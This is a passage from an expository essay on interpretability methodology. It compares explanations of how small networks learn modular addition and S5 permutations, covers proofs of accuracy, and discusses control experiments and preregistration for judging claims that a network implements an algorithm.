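In the last row, even unrestricted relabelling doesn't merge the Clock and the Pizza, although it usually merges almost everything. The two algorithms discard different information. The Clock's circle has 59 points, one for each sum, and the Pizza's disc has 1,770, one for each pair of numbers regardless of order, so no one-to-one map can match the two sets of points.

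### From remainders to permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with an associative operation in which one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five items, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another. Researchers have proposed three explanations of how networks that learn S5 work. These networks have one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number that depends on the first input x to a number that depends on the second input y, then applies a ReLU.

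Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix representation ρ (in the mathematical sense, not a layer's activations) assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). The network would look up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiply them, and score each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which occurs when z = xy. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles. The trace is then 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case.

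In a network trained on S5, the traces for two matrix representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the larger one, ρ(xy), raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in two architectures and seven groups, with four random starts each. Networks with different starts learned different matrix representations, so the researchers concluded that the networks share a family of circuits but not a particular circuit.

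Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup for S5 and S6 and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons test which coset the product belongs to. Suppose a neuron tests whether xy, which applies y first, moves item 5 to position 1. If y moves item 5 to position m, then x must move whatever is in position m to position 1. The neuron therefore only has to check whether y puts item 5 in the position from which x fills position 1. It can give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtract the value of y's position from the value of x's. The difference is 0 exactly when the product passes the test. A second neuron with the signs reversed responds to the negative differences, much as h₁ and h₂ do in the hand-built network for the equality task. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of item and position,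 identify any rearrangement.

Both papers can be right about this neuron. The value it assigns to x depends only on which of the five cosets contains x. Because the five values add up to zero, this value is also a weighted sum of entries of the four-dimensional matrix ρ(x), one of the two that Chughtai and colleagues found. The papers disagree about how the neurons work together, but Chughtai and colleagues don't explain how ReLUs multiply the matrices, and Stander and colleagues don't explain why the networks learn these particular values.

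Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (a different team from the developers of DAS), try to fill these gaps with rho-sets. A rho-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) only rearrange among themselves. For the four-dimensional matrices of S5, the smallest one consists of five evenly spaced vectors. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair b, b′ from the set, and its score for z is

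−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

where a is a fixed vector shared by all the neurons. Since the matrices only rearrange the set, we can replace b with ρ(x)b and b′ with ρ(y⁻¹)b′ without changing the sum. This gives

−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[a·(b − b′)].

The score now depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is the right answer. In that case, the ReLU is zero for the pairs with b = b′, which would otherwise lower the score most. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer always gets the highest score for the four-dimensional matrices in this example.

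For a single neuron's response to one input, their description is equivalent to the two earlier ones combined. They add an account of how the neurons fit together. This explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional matrix representations of this basic kind much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest rho-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

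### Proofs of accuracy as a test

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both did no harm. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. The integers modulo 53 have no cosets of the relevant kind, because 53 is prime, yet every intervention moved accuracy and loss in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results Stander and colleagues found were only weak evidence for it.

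Wu and colleagues therefore used another test, which Gross and colleagues had introduced: a good explanation should help us prove that the network is accurate with less work than trying every input. Trying every input for S5 means running the network on all 14,400 pairs. The shorter proof takes four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. Under the rho-set account this margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
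3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only weakens the guarantee. The method also protects against overly flexible alignment maps, because a map that handled each input pair separately would save no time: the proof would still have to check every pair.

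Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and compared three ways of proving their accuracy:

| | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Rho-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Rho-sets, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | |
| Cosets | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't fit the explanation. In some of these, the vector a varied between neurons, and these networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights. In others, some of the pairs b, b′ were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the sum the way Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral.

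All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so they share an algorithm if we ignore how the neurons work together. But the evidence for a shared rho-set circuit covers only 55 networks. The proofs revealed this difference between networks that had looked alike under the earlier descriptions.

A failed proof is less informative than a successful one. The coset account leaves many weights unspecified, and Wu and colleagues had to assume worst-case values for them to turn it into a proof. They accept that this may have been too pessimistic. Yip and colleagues had a similar problem with modular addition. The best bound they could guarantee on the integral's error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, but the actual error was 3% to 5%, so their explanation was evidently much better than the guarantee they could derive from it.

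## When does "computes X up to a transformation" become unfalsifiable?

When an explanation fails to yield a proof of accuracy, either the explanation or the proof may be at fault. Similarly, when a search for an alignment map fails, the network may not implement the algorithm, or the search may have missed a map that exists. A successful search is ambiguous too, because the class of maps may be so large that the search could hardly fail. To interpret either result, we need to know what would have counted against the claim.

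### What a claim excludes

"N computes X up to a transformation" means that some map in the class 𝒱 makes the network N pass the test T against the algorithm X. We can measure the content of this claim by what it excludes, which may be networks that give the same outputs as N but fail the test, or rival algorithms for the same function. If it excludes neither, it adds nothing to the statement that N gives the right answers.

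In a small case, we can count the excluded networks. Suppose a network for the hierarchical equality task has a hidden layer of two binary neurons, and each of the four combinations of B1 and B2 puts the neurons in a different state. There are 24 ways to assign states to combinations. Each amounts to choosing two of the three quantities B1, B2 and C, choosing which neuron holds which, and deciding whether to flip each neuron's values (3 × 2 × 4 = 24). If the layer holds C, the network simply outputs it. All 24 networks give the same answers, but the claim that they implement the three-gate circuit excludes different numbers of them:

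| Maps allowed | Networks that pass | Networks excluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23 |
| Reordering and flipping neurons | 8 | 16 |
| Invertible linear maps, plus constants | 8 | 16 |
| All one-to-one relabellings | 24 | 0 |

Allowing linear maps still excludes the networks that store C, because changing B1 must raise C in some cases and lower it in others, even when the source and base differ in the same way. The infinitely many linear maps therefore exclude just as many of these networks as the eight reorderings and flips do. To judge a class, we need to know which networks it accepts, not how many maps it contains. The number of networks excluded also depends on which ones we list, so it is useful mainly for comparing classes on the same list.

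We can compare rival algorithms similarly. In the task with three pairs of items, Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps fitted both formulas almost equally well, so a high score for one did not rule out the other.

Better tests can restore some of the lost content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X into two neurons and outputs 1 if either is 1. Three explanations fit its ordinary runs: the network uses the first neuron, the second, or both. If we prefer the smallest explanation, the first two tie, and no preference that treats the neurons alike can break the tie. But if we set the first neuron to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, so the network can't be using only the second. The same test on the second neuron leaves "both" as the only explanation. When explanations must match exactly, adding tests never increases the number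 that fit, and allowing a larger class of explanations never reduces it.

### Claims that cannot fail

With unrestricted maps, a claim can be unable to fail in principle, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows.

Other claims can be falsified, but not with the data at hand. A linear probe can usually fit any labels if there are few enough inputs, and Sutter and colleagues' reversible network could fit a small set of interventions but not a large one. More data or held-out data can reveal that such a claim is false, but only if we record something that would differ if it were.

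He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, make this last condition precise. They define D\* as the information that each trial provides, on average, for telling the network apart from the nearest one for which the claim is false, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best way. If D\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim needs on average at least

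log(1/α) / D\* trials.

With α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, this is about 300 trials. One example compares a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a chain that has no feedback. The two give identical outputs after a fixed delay, so their behaviour at that delay can't distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The effort needed to establish a claim is different from the claim's content. If we enlarge the class of maps, fewer networks make the claim false, so the nearest network that does can only be further away, and the claim can only become easier to establish. If no network could make the claim false, establishing it takes no effort.

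Finally, an analyst can protect a claim by enlarging the class of allowed transformations after each failure. If rotations fail, the analyst can try all linear maps, then a shallow reversible network, then a deeper one. The claim can be refuted for any one class, but the claim that some class will work is much harder to refute. If a false claim had an independent 5% chance of passing with each of five classes, it would pass at least once 23% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because the later classes are more flexible.

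*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. An analyst may still have good reason to allow more transformations, for example if the network turns out to store a variable non-linearly. The result is a new claim that needs new data and new controls, and the analyst should report the earlier failure.

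He and colleagues show that registering claims in advance is practical. They registered claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted the resources needed to test each claim. They then established 220 of the 223 claims, about nine in ten of them within the predicted range. The claims were mostly about sets of attention heads, so they didn't involve searching for a flexible map.

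### What a failed search shows

A search for a map can fail because no suitable map exists, because the optimizer missed one, or because there was too little data to learn one. For example, Sutter and colleagues found no map for the algorithm that carries the first item forward, although their theorem suggests that one exists. A failed search therefore refutes the claim only if the search would probably have found a map if one existed.

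Similarly, success supports the claim only if the search would probably have failed on a network that works differently. We can express both conditions with Bayes' rule. Let s be the chance that the search succeeds if the network uses the proposed algorithm, and f the chance that it succeeds if the network uses another method. Success multiplies the odds in favour of the algorithm by s/f, and failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). Some illustrative values:

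| | s | f | Odds after success | Odds after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow class, unreliable search | 0.3 | 0.01 | × 30 | × 0.71 |
| Very flexible class, reliable search | 0.9 | 0.8 | × 1.1 | × 0.5 |
| Well-chosen class, reliable search | 0.9 | 0.05 | × 18 | × 0.11 |

If only a narrow class of transformations is allowed, a match between the network and the algorithm is strong evidence that the network implements it, though failing to find a match means little. Even a match hardly changes the odds that the network implements the algorithm when the class is very flexible.

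To estimate s, we can train networks of the same size to follow the proposed algorithm under interchange interventions, and count how often the search finds it. Running the search at the input layer is a check that takes less compute. The first two items are present there, and copying both has the same effect as changing B1, so a search that fails there is probably inadequate. We can estimate f by training networks to follow a different algorithm.

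Sometimes we can prove that no map exists, for example when a layer merges inputs that the algorithm has to tell apart. That conclusion doesn't depend on how well we searched for a map.

### A procedure for testing the claim

Before running the search, the analyst should fix the algorithm, the class of maps, the inputs and interventions, and the score that counts as success. The analyst should also justify the class on grounds that don't depend on the result, such as the weight-space symmetries or the operations the next layer can perform. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends declaring these choices, but accepts that an analyst could still choose a class that favours a preferred explanation. Declaring the class does let readers see that it was an assumption.

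The analyst should then run exactly the same search on several controls:

| Control | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Untrained network, same algorithm | The map supplies most of the match |
| Trained network, nonsense algorithm | The search can make the network appear to follow almost any rule |
| Trained network, rival algorithm | The test can't tell the two algorithms apart |
| Network with the same outputs and a known different method | The claim adds little to what the outputs already show |

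Untrained networks are not enough as a control, because a search can also find parasite features in a trained network. In the trained Llama model, a search found a "carry" that adds 7 as easily as it found one that adds 10.

If B control networks go through the same search, the analyst can calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 20 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

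The right control also depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which linear probes on the language model Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of places. Probes on the input embeddings already explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the later layers, probes on the last layer still explained about 38%. Someone who compared the probes with guessing would attribute all of this to the later layers. A control that keeps the embeddings isolates what those layers add, which was a small but statistically clear improvement by the end of the trained model.

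The held-out inputs should include whole categories absent from the map's training data, such as new names or a different sentence structure. Random splits aren't enough, since a map for an untrained model worked on new sentences but failed on new names.

An analyst can plot accuracy against the complexity of the map, with one curve for the real network and one for each control. If the real network reaches high accuracy with simple maps and the controls match it only with complex ones, the results from the simple maps are evidence that the network implements the algorithm. If the curves rise together, the accuracy mostly reflects the flexibility of the map.

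Deleting the information at the variable's proposed location tests whether the network needs that variable. If performance barely changes, as with Llama's supposed carry digit, the claim is in doubt, though the network could also have a second copy of the variable elsewhere. Finally, the analyst should use the algorithm to predict something new, such as which unfamiliar inputs the network will get wrong.

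Few studies do all of this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic work states falsifiable hypotheses more often than input-based explanations such as attention heatmaps do, but that many current mechanistic interpretations still fall short. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that strongly worded claims can have strong evidence. It finds one paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm well supported because several methods agreed, the mathematical setting was simple, the predictions were specific and other groups had replicated the findings.

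### An invented example

Suppose an analyst claims that a network implements the three-gate circuit, allows a flexible class of maps, and finds one with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95% on 1,000 held-out interventions. The same search on 20 untrained copies of the network gives an average IIA of 93%.

The scores are high partly because the items come from a set of thirteen, so most pairs differ and the circuit usually answers "yes". It does so on 860 of the 1,000 interventions, so a network that always answered "yes" would score 86%. The average control gets those 860 right, plus 70 of the 140 on which the circuit answers "no". The trained network gets 90 of the 140. On these 140 interventions, the only ones that can distinguish the circuit from a constant "yes", the trained network scores 64% and the average control 50%.

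Four of the 20 untrained copies score at least 95%, so the p-value is (1 + 4)/21, or 0.24, and the trained network's score is only weak evidence that training produced the circuit. Treating 93% as an exact baseline would make the two-point difference look significant, at about 2.5 standard errors, because it ignores the variation among untrained copies.

Suppose the analyst had instead registered rotations as the class. The trained network scores 94%, while the untrained copies average 86% and none exceeds 88%. This lower score is much better evidence (p = 0.048) that training produced something like B1 and B2. The match with the circuit still isn't close, because the network gets 60 of the 140 "no" answers wrong. The score also doesn't rule out rival algorithms, which the analyst would have to test separately.

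### Predicting which answers will be wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a variable found on ordinary inputs helps predict a model's behaviour on unusual ones. The experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and change each task's inputs in two ways that make the model less accurate. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two limits, and one change replaces dollars with another currency.

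Their best method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether the model's answer to a new input is correct:

1. On ordinary inputs, use distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate a variable of the proposed algorithm.
2. Run the model on the new input and record the activations at that location.
3. Copy them into runs on several inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how well the resulting outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The better the match, the more likely the answer to the new input is to be correct.

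They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe on last token of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, new currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
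| Indirect object identification, names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts, another language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Multiple choice, added distractor | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. But for the price task, it depended on a rule for extracting the answer from the model's text. A version that used only the first few output tokens scored 0.62, no better than confidence.

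This is good evidence that the variables matter beyond the inputs used to find them. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly interpret the results as showing that the model tends to be right when it has matched a new input to an algorithm it already uses. But Huang and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores and probes, not with rival algorithms or more flexible maps. An algorithm with different intermediate variables might have predicted the errors equally well.

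Huang and colleagues also found that locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this relationship did not hold once IIA was close to 1. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest that when two locations have similar IIA, we should prefer the one that predicts better.

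### Judging the algorithm by what the network learns next

Morrison's learning-speed criterion makes predictions without an alignment map, so a flexible map can't be used to make a failed prediction fit. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tested it on 100 small networks that had learned 2x + 2. They retrained each network on six pairs of new functions, such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4. A network that doubles first should learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster. They assigned an algorithm to a network only if at least five of the six pairs indicated the same one.

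They assigned "double, then add two" to 13 networks, "add one, then double" to 54, and neither to 33. If each comparison were a coin toss, about 22% of networks would be assigned an algorithm by chance, but 67% were. This shows that the networks have consistent learning biases, but it is weaker evidence that an algorithm causes them. The six pairs are very similar, so anything that makes a network learn 4x + 4 quickly will probably help it learn 8x + 8 too.

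The usual methods did not reveal the same groups. Linear probes recovered both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every layer, as expected, since both are linear functions of the input. Measures of representational similarity showed no significant difference between the groups, and weight similarity differed only slightly.

Two further experiments used image classifiers that had learned to sort four shapes into two groups. A network that detects each shape separately should learn a new grouping more easily than one that detects a whole group at once. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, Morrison and colleagues classified 29 as detecting whole groups and 24 as detecting each shape separately. With three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

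The criterion has content, because it can distinguish networks with the same outputs and can be inconclusive. But it may measure something other than how a network currently computes. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network that visibly doubles its input and then adds two. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned functions such as 4x + 2 faster than functions such as 4x + 4, as expected. When they added a penalty for differences between the weights, the order reversed, so the criterion assigned the network the other algorithm, adding one and then doubling.

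Morrison and colleagues leave open whether this is an error or a reason to rethink what implementation means. The learning rule is clearly relevant to predicting how a network will adapt, but not to predicting what happens when we change an activation now, since the two versions respond identically. The method can't be applied to a network that can't learn, and it may need too much data for the largest language models.

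### Who decides which maps are complex?

How simple a map is depends on the language in which we describe it. This is a problem if we accept a claim only when a simple map works, as we might do to stop complex maps from making claims too easy to satisfy. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's two circuits, B2 = XNOR(D1, D2) and D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). Neither pair is simpler in itself, because D2 takes an extra gate to define if our basic terms are B1 and B2, and B2 takes an extra gate if they are D1 and D2.

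The problem also arises for ordinary measures of simplicity, such as the number of parameters. A rotation of a 512-dimensional layer has 130,816 free parameters. A reversible network that updates each half of the layer once, using a hidden layer of 100 neurons each time, has 102,400 weights, so it counts as simpler than the rotation even though it is non-linear. According to a standard theorem, description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant. This is little help here because the constant can easily be larger than the differences between the maps we want to compare.

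The objection is strong against a rule such as "choose the simplest map that passes", but weaker against comparisons with controls. For each class of maps, the gap between the real network's score and the control's is the same however we measure complexity. The measure affects only the order of the classes on the plot. If the gap is large for every class except the most flexible ones, changing the order won't remove it.

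However, controls can't settle which classes of transformations to try. If we allow relabelling by discrete logarithms, a network that has memorised a multiplication table passes as one that adds logarithms. A second network known to have memorised the table would reveal the problem, but an untrained network would not, because its answers would be wrong. The network's own operations are a less arbitrary language for describing transformations than most, because we can check whether the next layer could use the recoded values directly. Compact proofs offer another constraint.

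### Are prediction and control enough?

A pragmatist may reply that we don't need to settle what a network "really" implements, as long as the explanation helps us predict and control it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept any one-to-one map for implementation because it gives control in principle, and they use prediction to decide which implementations are explanatory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also sympathetic to pragmatism, but warns that a test of usefulness, like any other test, can mislead if it lacks controls and a measure of uncertainty.

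The pragmatists' reply is persuasive if the explanation lets us predict or control the network's behavior in ways we couldn't before. An unrestricted map may give us only control we already had. An explanation is useful only if it helps us do better than we could with the outputs alone or with a rival explanation. Pragmatists therefore need the same control experiments as everyone else, though they can stop once the explanation works for their purpose.

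How much of a mechanism someone needs to know depends on what they plan to do with it. He and colleagues studied ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting points. To switch the model's answer on one task reliably, they had to change one attention head in one run and five in another. This difference matters to someone who plans to edit one head, but someone who only wants to predict the two models' answers can ignore it, because the models were 99% and 97% accurate.
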